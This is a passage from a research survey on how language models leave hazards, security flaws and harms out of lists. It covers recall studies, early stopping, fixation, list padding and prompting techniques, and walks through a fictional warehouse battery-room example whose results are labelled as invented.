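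The larger application, an imitation bank, had 63 known flaws. GPT-5 covered 46 of them (73%) when given only the diagram and 54 (86%) when also given some of the project's documents. A Microsoft tool that derives threats from a fixed library covered 35 (56%). The tool missed all ten flaws in the bank's AI customer support, while GPT-5 at its best covered all ten.

More documents did not always help. With a further batch, GPT-5 covered four new flaws but dropped six that it had covered before. Its total fell from 54 to 52, while the two lists merged covered 58. Some of the difference between the lists may be ordinary variation between runs.

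The scores also depend on how leniently the expert matched threats to flaws. In *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (2026), a model listed 12 threats for a system with a hidden reference list of 11. The model's list fully covered five of the 11 and partly covered the other six. Its recall is 45% if partial matches count for nothing, 73% if they count as half and 100% if they count in full.

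Models do worse when their lists are compared with good human lists. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six AI tools with lists by novices and experts, for two systems that use biometric authentication. The tools performed poorly overall, and particularly on expert-level threats. The way the tools prompted the model mattered about as much as the model's reasoning ability. *Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling* (Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise, 2026) found that lists of privacy threats could become more complete when several AI agents imitated a team meeting.

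A long list may add nothing to what people already have. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), researchers studying a protocol for payments by AI agents ran a threat-modelling tool based on GPT-5.3 on five designs. All 124 threats it produced matched something in the researchers' own catalogue. They had given the tool the same definitions they used for the catalogue, which may have increased the overlap.

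### Recall by class of flaw

Studies of code can show which kinds of flaw a model misses. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five configurations of Claude models search ten small JavaScript applications, five times each. The reference list was 44 findings from a scanner made by their employer, Snyk, so the scanner scores 100% by definition. The highest recall among the Claude configurations was 81%.

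| Class of flaw | Recall, from the lowest configuration to the highest |
|---|---|
| Passwords written into the code | 100% |
| System commands built from a user's input | 100% |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 50–53% |
| Insecure connections | 0–80% |
| No limit on the use of resources | 8–48% |
| Faulty cleaning of a user's input | 0–20% |

Tal and colleagues gave credit for naming the right class even if the model pointed to the wrong line, so stricter scoring would probably lower these figures.

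Several of the weak classes involve a missing limit or check, so the code has no line for a model to detect, as it would with a dangerous command. The eye-rinsing station missing from the battery-charging room is a similar gap. This could be one reason models miss both, though the study did not test it.

More recent models still skip whole classes of defects unless somebody names them. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, Momeu and Sen (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash audit git2, a package that lets Rust programs use a C library. When told only to look for defects, both models found memory errors that nobody had reported publicly, but neither reported any unnecessary use of unsafe code, which bypasses Rust's safety checks. When Momeu and Sen asked Opus 5.5 for that class alone, one audit reported 28 cases, and the model that scored the findings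 rated none of them false.

Opus 5.5 could evidently find unnecessary unsafe code all along. But such code is not a bug while it works, so an auditor told to look for "defects" might reasonably leave it out. Documentation that omits a condition for using a function safely is a fairer example. Without a prompt for this class, no audit found a case that was not already public. When prompted for it, both models found some, but never more than three per audit, possibly because git2 has few.

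Models also have trouble with flaws that have no single location. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) tested several AI scanners on an old version of an encryption library. The IBM researchers checked the matches for nine flaws by hand, and every scanner had missed the same one. That flaw broke a rule about how successive encryptions relate, so no single call in the code was wrong. The omission resembles the gap in the engineering lists that covered a system's parts but not how they work together.

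Recall can be much higher on a narrow task. The guided system in *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026), which looks for one family of flaws, missed about 6–8% of the files marked as vulnerable in its reference lists. About a quarter of its reports matched nothing on those lists, partly because the lists were incomplete.

### Stopping after the first finds

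A model may report a few flaws and leave out the rest. To measure this, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, had a language model insert one, three, five or nine flaws into ordinary code files. They then gave five models a list of 25 classes of flaw and asked which were present. All five models are now old, and one of them had inserted the flaws. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B, and the average number found is calculated from its recall.

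| Flaws inserted | Recall in C | Found in C | Recall in Python | Found in Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 0.9 | 51% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 62% | 1.9 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 54% | 2.7 | 51% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 46% | 4.2 | 59% | 5.3 |

In C, C++ and JavaScript, every model had much lower recall with nine flaws than with one. Pushkar and colleagues describe this as the models giving up after finding a few. If so, the models found more flaws before stopping when there were more to find, so they did not stop at a fixed number. The model that inserted the flaws may also have failed to insert all nine, which would make the measured recall too low.

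Recall might also fall because listing some flaws makes a model less likely to list the rest. The Python results are evidence against this explanation. The models answered with the same codes for every programming language, so if the written list alone caused the fall, recall should have fallen in Python too.

Models can also find one instance of a flaw and miss others of the same kind. In the largest application that Tal and colleagues tested, the best configuration found some representative problems but did not list the other instances. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) recommends checking similar code after finding a flaw. In that study, AI agents stopped reporting serious flaws in small utilities after one or two audits, but larger programs took substantially more rounds.

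Asking for a set number of findings can keep a model searching. Three of DeepSeek's audits of git2 mostly repeated flaws from the public bug tracker and ended within 19 minutes, having spent at most $0.40 of a $10 budget. Without extra guidance, its three audits found 18, 0 and 14 defects that were not yet public. With a target of 25 findings, they found 30, 30 and 22, but only about a third of all the findings had adequate evidence and no other fault in the report.

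The target made no such difference to Opus 5.5. It reported 26 findings when asked for at least 60, and stopped after 16 minutes. Momeu and Sen also set the target of 25 for a package with few defects left, to see whether the models would make some up. Neither model did, and each audit reported one or two findings, all real.

Some models rarely warn the reader that they may have stopped searching too soon. In *MExAS* (2026), agents had to find every answer in a large collection of documents. OpenAI's coding agent Codex acknowledged in 16 of 200 runs that its search might be incomplete. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 72 of 100.

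### Flaws that a model considers and rejects

A model can also leave out a flaw because it examined the flaw and classified it as harmless. Wu and colleagues at IBM scanned Pillow, an image-handling library, ten times with the same small model. Their software gave the model each suspicious place in the code to assess, so the model had little opportunity to overlook one. Findings that appeared in some scans were missing from others 1,087 times. In 98% of these cases, the model had classified the code as safe.

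*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four WordPress plugins, each with one known flaw, using five prompts and running each prompt three times. For one plugin, no model found the flaw in 90 attempts. Some models examined the right lines but concluded that they were safe because the program had already cleaned the user's input. They missed that the code changed the input again afterwards.

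A reassuring comment can have the same effect. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), every model approved a faulty condition in one task because a comment and the description of the change both described what the code was supposed to do. Asking such a model to list more flaws may not help, because it has already accepted the faulty condition as correct.

### Agreement between repeated reviews

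A model that reviews the same code several times may report a similar number of findings each time, even though the findings differ. Ten scans of Pillow each reported between 125 and 147 findings, but together they reported 243 different ones.

| Reviews | Runs | Different findings | In every run | In only one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tal and colleagues, findings on Snyk's list | 5 | 158 | 134 (85%) | 24 or fewer |
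| Tal and colleagues, other findings | 5 | 161 | 22 (14%) | 80 (50%) |
| Momeu and Sen, Opus 5.5 without extra guidance | 3 | 32 | 10 (31%) | 12 (38%) |
| Wu and colleagues, Pillow | 10 | 243 | 56 (23%) | 55 (23%) |

The rows are not directly comparable, because appearing in every run is harder when there are more runs.

Agreement between runs is not evidence that a finding is right. In one of Snyk's test applications, all 25 model runs reported a database flaw that could not exist, because the function they flagged only printed text. In another, all 25 reported a database flaw that was missing from the reference list but is probably real.

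Models can also miss the same flaws in every run. In the study by Neef and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same result in all three repeats for 95% of plugin and prompt combinations, partly because it often missed the flaw all three times. In Snyk's test, one Claude configuration matched the same 25 findings on the reference list in all five runs and never matched any others on the list.

The IBM researchers' ten scans of Pillow together reported four of the 21 flaws that its developers later disclosed in that version. Sixteen of the 21 never reached the model. The scanning software had no rule for eight of those sixteen, so repeating the scan would not have found them.

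### Lists of people and harms

To measure what a list leaves out, an evaluator needs items that can be confirmed independently of the list and a way to decide when two items are the same. Known software flaws come closest to meeting both needs, because each belongs to particular code and a test can often confirm it. Sorting these flaws into standard classes then shows which kinds a model misses. Evaluators lack good reference lists for engineering, but a drawing at least shows which parts a list should cover. Harms to people are harder to check, because nobody can name everyone whom a hiring system affects, and people may disagree about whether an effect is a harm. Studies of lists of these harms therefore seldom report recall, the share of known items that a list includes.

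Most of the tools aim to help people think of more harms. *RiskLens* (2026) describes AHA!, an early tool from 2023 that uses a language model to write examples of how an AI system's failures could harm different groups. *Farsight* (2024) presents a tool that shows developers news reports of related incidents while a model suggests uses, affected groups and harms. The researchers tested it with 42 participants, comparing it with commonly used resources and with a simpler version that showed only one directly affected group for each use.

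Some participants disputed the harms that Farsight suggested for people who do not use the product. But *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that most of the publicly reported incidents it examined harmed people who were not using the system. Deleting these suggestions may therefore leave out the groups that most need to be listed.

People can also shorten a model's list for practical reasons. For *ECHO* (2025), researchers asked a model who would shape or be affected by a system that screens job applicants. Its answer included labour unions and advocacy groups, but the researchers kept their survey manageable by limiting it to four groups: applicants, marginalised applicants, the developer and the hiring company.

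The choice of human comparison group limits which omissions a study can detect. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) had AI agents play different stakeholders and discuss the risks of companion chatbots. The people in its comparison study were young users from outside the West, and none were mental health clinicians or social workers. The study therefore could not show whether the agents missed risks that a clinician would have raised. The researchers also warn that simulated stakeholders can become caricatures.

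### Changing the stakeholder

In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model reports different risks when the prompt names a different stakeholder. They used three proposed systems, for medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles and fraud detection. GPT-4o named nine stakeholders for each, such as surgeons, patients and family members. The researchers wrote each stakeholder into the description of the system, reworded the result in six ways and had a model choose the relevant risks from an IBM catalogue. They kept a risk only if the model chose it under every wording that had produced any risks.

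The researchers counted a conflict whenever a risk was on one stakeholder's final list but not on another's. They found conflicts over 20 of 30 risks in fraud detection (67%), 14 of 25 for vehicles (56%) and 10 of 47 in medical diagnosis (21%). The model chose no risks for one fraud detection stakeholder under any wording, and the researchers left that stakeholder out of the results.

The low figure for medical diagnosis does not mean the lists were more complete. Each of the other 37 risks was either on all nine lists or on none. Since the strict rule removed most risks, many of the 37 were probably on none, even though the model had chosen each at least once.

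The strict rule could also create conflicts by chance. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of choosing a risk under each wording, whoever the stakeholder is. It would choose that risk under all six independent wordings only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). With nine stakeholders, there would be about a 94% chance that the risk ended up on some lists but not others. Yadav and colleagues did not run the same stakeholder nine times for comparison, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the disagreement comes from the stakeholder. They also had no real surgeons or patients to compare with.

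### What different professions list

The AI risks people list depend on the work they do. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected about 460,000 model cards, the pages where developers describe the models they share on the website Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained no real information, usually because the developer had not filled in the template.

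The researchers extracted 37,401 risk mentions from the remaining cards and compared them with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and 869 incidents from a public database. They used GPT-4o for much of the sorting. The table combines their two largest categories in one row, where the researchers' share is what remains after subtracting the other shares.

| Kind of risk | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
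|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and toxic content, or technical failures and limits | 81% | 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use, including fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers focused on bias and on what their models do badly, while researchers covered effects on society far more. Malicious use and misinformation made up a smaller share of the risks each group covered than of recorded incidents. The incident database takes its cases from the news, which is less likely to report slow harms, so these differences do not prove that researchers worry too much about society.

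These figures measure the share of a profession's writing that covers each topic, not how completely it covers that topic. A profession that writes a great deal about bias will have a small share for fraud even if it has listed every kind of fraud.

Users have different concerns again. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analysed Reddit posts and comments about seven chatbots and found that people most often reported wrong or unreliable answers. A reference list drawn from Reddit would have gaps too. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) built such a list and notes that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so the list probably under-represents harms to older people, women and people who do not speak English.

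A language model trained on such lists could have the same gaps. Copying might make this worse, since 96% of the risk sections on Hugging Face were exact duplicates, although companies often remove duplicates before training. Models also learn from news reports, which cover fraud well. None of these studies tested whether models have the same gaps as the lists. If they do, a model asked for the risks of an image generator would probably list bias and poor image quality but often leave out scams, even though fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15% of the recorded incidents.

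## Finding out why a hazard is missing

The gaps described in the last two sections recur often enough that a reader can predict some of them. Closing a gap is harder, because the same hazard can be missing for several reasons. In the fictional battery-charging room, the model listed twelve hazards but none of the four in the emergency group. It may have left them out because it suppresses items already listed, but other reasons are possible.

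### Reasons other than suppression

Common hazards may simply fill the list before rare ones get a turn. Chen and colleagues give a formula for how bad this can get. If $K$ favourite answers have a combined probability of $\alpha$, then $N$ independent attempts will on average produce at most

$$K + N(1-\alpha)$$

different answers. Suppose twelve favourite hazards have 98% of the probability. Fifty attempts, each naming one hazard, will then find at most 12 + 50 × 0.02 = 13 different hazards on average. More attempts did little for the models on the hard formula puzzles either. Tripling the number raised Claude Opus 4's recall by less than two percentage points and lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's by almost ten. Within a single list a model mostly avoids repeating itself, so the favourites run out eventually, but a list of twelve may end before they do.

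Training may strengthen a model's tendency to list the typical hazards. A chat model first learns from ordinary text, and then post-training teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters favour answers that were already more probable under the model before post-training, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A model that learned these preferences perfectly would still lean towards a typical hazard list.

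Researchers disagree about how much this matters and which stage of training causes it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study that attributes it to preference training. After that training, for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a factual test, all the answers to a given question meant the same thing. Many factual questions have only one right answer, so these figures are less alarming than they sound. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) instead attributes the problem to training models to follow instructions. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, the stage differs between model families, and some models give answers that are more varied than they should be.

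The model may also lack the facts, though this is unlikely for well-documented hazards. More likely, it can recall a fact in only one direction. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 could directly produce 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74% when the question reversed it. On multiple-choice questions, none of the 13 models did clearly worse on the reversed version. A model may likewise connect a blocked exit with a battery room when a prompt mentions both, yet never produce "blocked exit" when given only "battery room".

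### Fixation

Early items may also set the theme for later ones. Psychologists call it fixation when people keep returning to a familiar line of thought. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, looked for fixation by asking 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o for fitness product ideas. Each person or session gave ten ideas, one at a time, with the earlier ideas in view. A model then sorted every idea by its health goal, the psychological need it served and the product's form, using 28 categories in total.

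An idea could add up to three new categories. On average, people added 1.020 per idea and GPT-4o added 1.023. The researchers interpret these low rates as a sign of fixation in both. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, did no better, at 0.992.

Three new categories per idea is too high a standard, though. Somebody who picked categories evenly at random, ignoring earlier ideas, would sometimes repeat a category and so add only about 1.75 new ones per idea. If some categories were more popular than others, the rate would be even lower. So at least part of the apparent fixation could come from common ideas coming up repeatedly in place of rare ones. Removing or replacing a session's earlier ideas would have separated the two explanations, but this was not done in any session.

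The first ideas are a better test of crowding out, because nothing came before them. In groups of ten people, the first ideas covered 14.3 of the 28 categories on average, compared with 8.7 in groups of ten GPT-4o sessions and 4.2 in groups of ten GPT-5.6 Sol sessions. Crowding out by earlier items cannot explain why the models' first ideas covered fewer categories.

There is also some evidence that text already in the prompt narrows what follows. When Deng and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as a particular ordinary person, such as a retired politician, ideas varied more between sessions, but each session added fewer new categories (0.875 per idea). In another condition, the model first wrote ten short titles, then made them bolder and more distinct before expanding them. This raised the rate to 1.354, while a similar procedure did not raise it for people. GPT-4o could evidently cover more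 categories than it did, but this prompt both delayed the details and asked for variety, so either could explain the gain.

A model may copy the form of earlier text as well as its subject. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) gave seven models a sentence and had them complete another. After a sentence with a phrase like "gave a toy to a man", the models used the same construction more often, especially when the new sentence was about the same person. Completions that copied the construction also shared more words and meaning with the earlier sentence. If hazard lists work the same way, a list that opens with "fan fails" and "charger fails" may continue with other parts that fail and leave out trucks parked in front of an exit.

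### Lists of conventional length

In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) also studied fixation, on a larger scale. They wrote 81 design tasks, from irrigation systems to political campaigns, and varied the adjectives in them. They gave the tasks to five models with 25 prompts, including plain requests and versions of methods that designers use to escape familiar ideas. They measured each idea's novelty by how far its meaning was from the ideas that the plain requests had produced. Elaborate design methods generally worked less well than short instructions to go beyond obvious answers or to avoid categories already used.

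This shows that models return to familiar solutions unless somebody steers them away, but crowding out would have the same result. Carichon and colleagues did not test whether the first idea on a list influenced the tenth.

The same experiment is better evidence that models stop at a conventional length. The plain prompts asked for as many solutions as possible, with at most two sentences each. On average across all 25 prompts, Llama 3.1 70B listed 9 ideas, Gemini 2.5 Flash 10, GPT-4o 13, and Qwen3 and Grok 4.1 Fast 20 each. Each answer could run to 8,192 tokens, enough for well over a hundred ideas of that length, so the token limit is a poor explanation for the short lists.

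Reasoning before answering may make lists longer or shorter. *ListQA* (2026) tested models on questions whose answers were lists of at least three items. With reasoning, the open models almost never gave lists that were too short, but GPT-5.4 mini gave them more often.

### Opposite predictions about neighbours

Fixation and suppression can both leave gaps in a list, but they should have opposite effects on hazards closely related to one already listed. After a model lists "acid burns", fixation should make "acid mist" more likely because the model stays with acid, while suppression, if it spreads to related hazards, should make "acid mist" less likely. Deng and colleagues blur this difference by describing part-list cuing, which makes the rest of a list harder to remember, as one route to fixation in people.

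The evidence from inside language models fits fixation better, because earlier answers make related ones more likely. Leckie and colleagues also found that models gave lower probabilities to animals that started a new group than to animals that continued the current one.

Repeated words are a possible exception. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) had models classify nouns as living or non-living, showing them each noun four times with other nouns in between. All seven base models, which had no post-training, became more confident of the right answer. Most of the eight post-trained instruct models gained less, and two became less confident. Among the Qwen 2.5 instruct models, the gain shrank with size and became a loss at 14 billion parameters. So repeating a word can hinder some models, but the experiment did not test words with related meanings.

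### Six tests

A reader can separate most of these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Every condition needs many fresh runs with the same model and settings, and whoever scores the lists should not know which condition produced each one.

1. **Ask directly whether the hazard applies.** Describe the room and ask whether parked trucks could block its exit. If the model agrees, and rejects hazards that do not apply, it does not lack the fact. If it disagrees, it may lack the fact or need more information about the room.

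2. **Ask for the group alone.** Request only hazards to do with emergencies and the surroundings. If the blocked exit appears, the model can produce it, and something about the full list keeps it out. If the model recognises the hazard but still does not list it, it probably has trouble recalling it. Switching on reasoning is then worth a try. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models had failed to produce directly, but at most 20% of those they had not stored.

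3. **Delete the earlier items and continue the list.** Give the model its own twelve hazards and ask for twelve more, then repeat the request in a fresh run without the original twelve. If emergencies become more common after the deletion, the earlier items were holding them back, through either fixation or suppression. If they become rarer, the earlier items were helping by getting the common hazards out of the way, which supports crowding out.

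4. **Seed the list.** Start some lists with two emergency hazards, some with two electrical ones and some with neutral text of equal length, such as the warehouse's opening hours. Then ask for ten hazards. Compared with neutral text, emergency seeds should make other emergency hazards more common under fixation and rarer under suppression. Electrical seeds should make them rarer under fixation and have little effect under suppression.

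5. **Ask for 40 items instead of 12.** If emergencies appear further down, the model had stopped too early or common hazards had taken the first twelve places. This test cannot separate the two. If they are still missing, a longer list will not solve the problem, and fixation or a lack of knowledge becomes more likely.

6. **Switch off any repetition penalty.** If the missing hazards appear, the software was suppressing them. If nothing changes, the penalty was not the cause, though the model's own suppression still could be.

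None of these tests detects the effect of post-training. Detecting it requires comparing the base and instruct versions of an open model. Since base models do not reliably follow instructions, both versions should be given the start of a document that ends with a heading and the number 1. If the base model lists emergencies more often, post-training is probably part of the reason the instruct model leaves them out, but the comparison does not show which stage of post-training is responsible.

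### The battery room over 50 runs

Suppose the warehouse manager runs these tests 50 times per condition, using a product that applies a frequency penalty of 0.5 by default. The two emergency seeds are the missing eye-rinsing station and acid reaching a drain, so the manager counts the runs in which the model adds the missing ventilation alarm, the blocked exit, or both. The results are invented.

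| Condition | Runs that list the alarm or the exit |
|---|---|
| Ask for 12 hazards | 6 of 50 (12%) |
| Ask for the emergency group alone | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| Ask for 12 more after the original 12 | 22 of 50 (44%) |
| Same request, original 12 deleted | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| Ask for 10 after two emergency hazards | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| Ask for 10 after two electrical hazards | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| Ask for 10 after neutral text | 8 of 50 (16%) |
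| Ask for 40 hazards | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| Ask for 12 hazards, penalty switched off | 7 of 50 (14%) |

When the manager asks directly, the model agrees in 46 of 50 runs that trucks could block the exit. It agrees in only 3 of 50 that the forklifts' lithium cells could catch fire, which is impossible because the batteries are lead-acid. Together with the 94% for the group alone, these results rule out a lack of knowledge as the reason the model left out the blocked exit. The penalty makes no real difference.

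The deletion test supports the crowding-out explanation. When the model can see the original twelve hazards, it has to find new ones, and it mentions emergencies in 44% of runs. When those twelve are deleted, it lists hydrogen and acid burns again and mentions emergencies in only 14% of runs.

To judge the seeding test, the manager needs to know how much of the difference could be chance. For rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ over $n_1$ and $n_2$ runs, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

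$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Emergency seeds gave 48% and neutral text 16%, a difference of 32 points, with an interval from 15 to 49 that excludes zero. In this invented case, listing some emergency hazards makes the model more likely to list others, the opposite of what we would expect from suppression.

The results for the electrical seeds are less conclusive. The seeds lowered the rate from 16% to 6%, as fixation predicts, but the interval runs from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 2. With the same rates over 200 runs per condition, it would run from a fall of 16 points to a fall of 4. The interval formula is also rough when a count is as low as three, so an exact test would be safer.

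### How the tests can mislead

A yes/no question is a poor test of knowledge without controls. Survey designers avoid such questions because people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that language models can instead be biased towards "no". Five models answered questions about legal texts, either by choosing between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", or by answering yes or no. In English, switching to yes/no increased the number of answers equivalent to the second label by 31% to 203%. Four of the five models leaned towards "no" even when asked whether they disagreed. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

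When asked about hazards, a model may instead lean towards agreeing. *SafetyALFRED* (2026), which tested models on household scenes, found that they sometimes named hazards that did not exist, often because they were being too careful. The manager therefore needs two kinds of control, false hazards such as the lithium fire, which the model should reject, and hazards from the model's own list, which it should accept. If the model had agreed to the lithium fire in 40 of 50 runs, the manager could have concluded very little from its 46 agreements about the exit. Offering the labels "applies" and "does not apply" also avoids the word "no".

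Rewording a request can also change the results for a reason other than the one being tested. Asking for "emergencies and surroundings" keeps other groups of hazards from competing for places in the list, but it also implies that a missing eyewash station counts as a hazard. Some models may have left it out only because they interpreted "hazard" as something that starts an accident. The emergency seeds have the same implication, so the rise from 16% to 48% may be partly due to a clearer request.

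One check is to add a sentence to every condition, including the plain request, saying that missing safeguards and blocked escape routes count. If this closes the gap between the seeded and neutral lists, the hint explained it. Another is to seed the list with an unusual hazard from a different group, such as a fault that nobody passed on at shift change. If that also brings out emergencies, the seeds are broadening the request, and fixation is not the explanation. It also helps to word each condition in several ways and spread the runs among them. Braun used only one wording per condition and warns that others might have given different results.

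Testing many conditions also raises the risk of a false positive. With eight independent comparisons and no real differences, there is about a one in three chance that at least one 95% interval will exclude zero. The manager should decide beforehand which comparison matters most.

### The experiment that would settle it

No published study appears to have run the seeding test on hazard lists, so the claim that suppression causes missing hazards remains untested.

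A hazard that appears in about half of the lists, such as a battery crushing a hand or foot, would be a better place to start than the emergency group. The model lists emergency hazards so rarely after neutral text that their rate has little room to fall. If seeds from the crushing hazard's own group lowered its rate from 50% to 30%, the 95% confidence interval for the fall would be 1 to 39 percentage points with 50 runs per condition and 11 to 29 with 200.

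A fall like that would support the hypothesis, particularly if it appeared in several models and groups of hazards, grew with the number of seeds and persisted when the wording changed. A rise would count against it. Showing that seeds have no effect would take more work, because a researcher would need about 770 runs per condition to narrow the interval to five points either side of zero.

Suppression could be present even when the result is near zero, if fixation cancelled it out. Seeds that share a word with the missing hazard would help distinguish the two, because suppression in models acts mainly on words. For example, "battery falls from the hoist" and "strain from lifting" are both handling hazards, but only the first begins with the same word as "battery crushes a hand or foot". If only the first seed lowered the rate, suppression would be the likely cause. The scorer would have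 to count hazards regardless of wording, since a model that avoids "battery" may write "crushed fingers" instead and leave nothing out.

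## Prompting for each class of hazard separately

A user can ask for a missing hazard without knowing why the model left it out. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported unnecessary unsafe code only when Momeu and Sen asked for it by name. The warehouse manager could likewise ask for emergency hazards, but would first have to realise that emergencies are a group worth asking about. Choosing the groups is the hard part, and most users will try simpler changes to the prompt first.

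### Describing the system

A model can't list a hazard that depends on a fact nobody gave it, such as the size of the vents. Writing a description first also lets someone correct mistakes before they reach the hazard list.

*From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes a three-phase tool from Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute. An engineer writes a short description of the system, the tool turns it into a list of what the system should do, and the engineer corrects that list. The model then proposes hazards under categories based on safety standards, in a fixed format that makes duplicates easier to find. In the last phase, the tool helps estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, and whether people could avoid it.

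SafeTRANS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes the developers' trial of the approach on a small manufacturing case. The approach produced better and more clearly structured hazards than an ordinary model and took less of the experts' time than the usual workshops. But its list was less complete than the one experts made on their own. The approach combined the reviewed description with engineered prompts and retrieved documents, so the comparison doesn't show how much the description contributed. An engineer who forgets to mention the exit may also fail to notice that it is missing from the tool's version.

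A longer description does not always lead to an analysis that covers more. Tetteh and colleagues had their STPA tool analyse itself from descriptions of 66, 227 and 490 words, all with the same components, and the analyses covered 16, 12 and 15 of 21 general principles. The content of the description did matter. The shortest version left out the part of the tool that compares answers from several models, and the resulting analysis did not include the principle about that part.

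Irrelevant detail can make a model worse at recognising hazards. In the household scenes of *SafetyALFRED*, one model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 44.4% with longer prompts that also described the robot's task. A good description therefore names every part, person and place but can be brief.

### Asking for a long list

Models often stop after ten or twenty items. Users can ask for more, but the model may then pad the list.

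Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, gave eight open models 558 real documents, such as emails and receipts, and asked for every item of a certain kind. When a document held fewer items than the stated minimum, 55.4% of the lists were too long, compared with 34.5% when the prompt set no minimum. One email contained a single request, but a Qwen model told to list at least three returned that request, a sentence that asked for nothing, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". About half of the added entries were real text from the document, so checking that they occurred there would not have caught them.

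The minimum did not cause padding when the document contained enough items. Asking for 20 hazards is therefore probably safe for the whole battery room, which has at least that many, but asking for 20 emergency hazards encourages the model to pad the list.

When models were told that fewer items were fine, their lists were no longer too long on average, but they missed more of the true items. Asking for "up to" a certain number also encouraged padding, and 42.7% of lists were too long.

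These models were finding items in a text, and leading models may pad their lists less. Barali and Paudel cite a test in which GPT-5.5 filled a list with invented content in only 3 of 20 trials. They also cite an experiment by Ivgi and colleagues in which models had to recall 25 facts when at most 10 existed, a task closer to listing hazards. The lists moved from correct facts to invented ones and then to repeats. If hazard lists follow the same pattern, the last items need the most checking.

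Some developers accept this drawback. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* describes a tool that asks GPT-4o for 50 unsafe control actions or accident scenarios in one prompt, whereas an earlier approach asked for one at a time. The developers argue that the model produces more varied items when those it has already written are in its context. An engineer then deletes the items that do not apply.

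### Asking "what else?"

A follow-up question lets a model that stopped early add more hazards, and with the first list in view, it should be less likely to repeat the common ones. But the question also implies that more hazards exist. Barali and Paudel tested a blunter version, in which software returned an error message because the list was too short. The share of padded lists from one Qwen model rose from 10% to 69%.

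Asking for the same things in different ways may work better. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* built an STPA dataset from 100 patents and had four models find the components in each system. One prompt asked for the sensors in the text, while others had the model start from the system's interfaces, required functions or control loops. Each prompt asked for the full list without showing the model its earlier answers, and the researchers merged the results.

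| Method | Recall | Precision | Items listed for every 10 real components |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 66% | 57% | 11 |
| Two prompts | 88% | 33% | 27 |
| Four prompts | 92% | 17% | 54 |
| Four prompts, then four checks of each item | 81% | 74% | 11 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the averages. Some of the gain probably came from simply asking again, which the next section covers.

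Precision fell mainly because the lists contained several names for one component, such as "front radar" and "obstacle detection sensor". In the checks, the model voted on whether each item was real and whether it duplicated another. This removed most of the false and duplicate items, but also about one in nine of the real components the prompts had found. It is therefore safer to use a model's checks to flag doubtful hazards than to delete them.

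### Supplying examples

Examples show a model what counts as a hazard and how much detail to give. In *SafetyALFRED*, prompts with examples raised one model's accuracy at recognising hazards from 35.1% to 49.2% when it had only images to work from.

But examples don't guarantee the right detail. Wu and colleagues tested nine models on car hazards and put three worked examples in every prompt, and the models still left out bends and slippery roads. The test had no prompts without examples, so it can't show whether the examples helped.

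People remember less of a list after seeing part of it, which is one reason to be careful about including examples in a prompt. The greater danger with models is probably that they keep to the same subject as the examples.

One precaution is to take the prompt's examples from a different system, which shows the model the form of a good answer without giving it any of the items. *ECHO* gave GPT-4 a list of people affected by a loan application system, then asked for the people affected by systems for hiring and for diagnosing disease. It didn't test other kinds of examples.

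### Assigning roles

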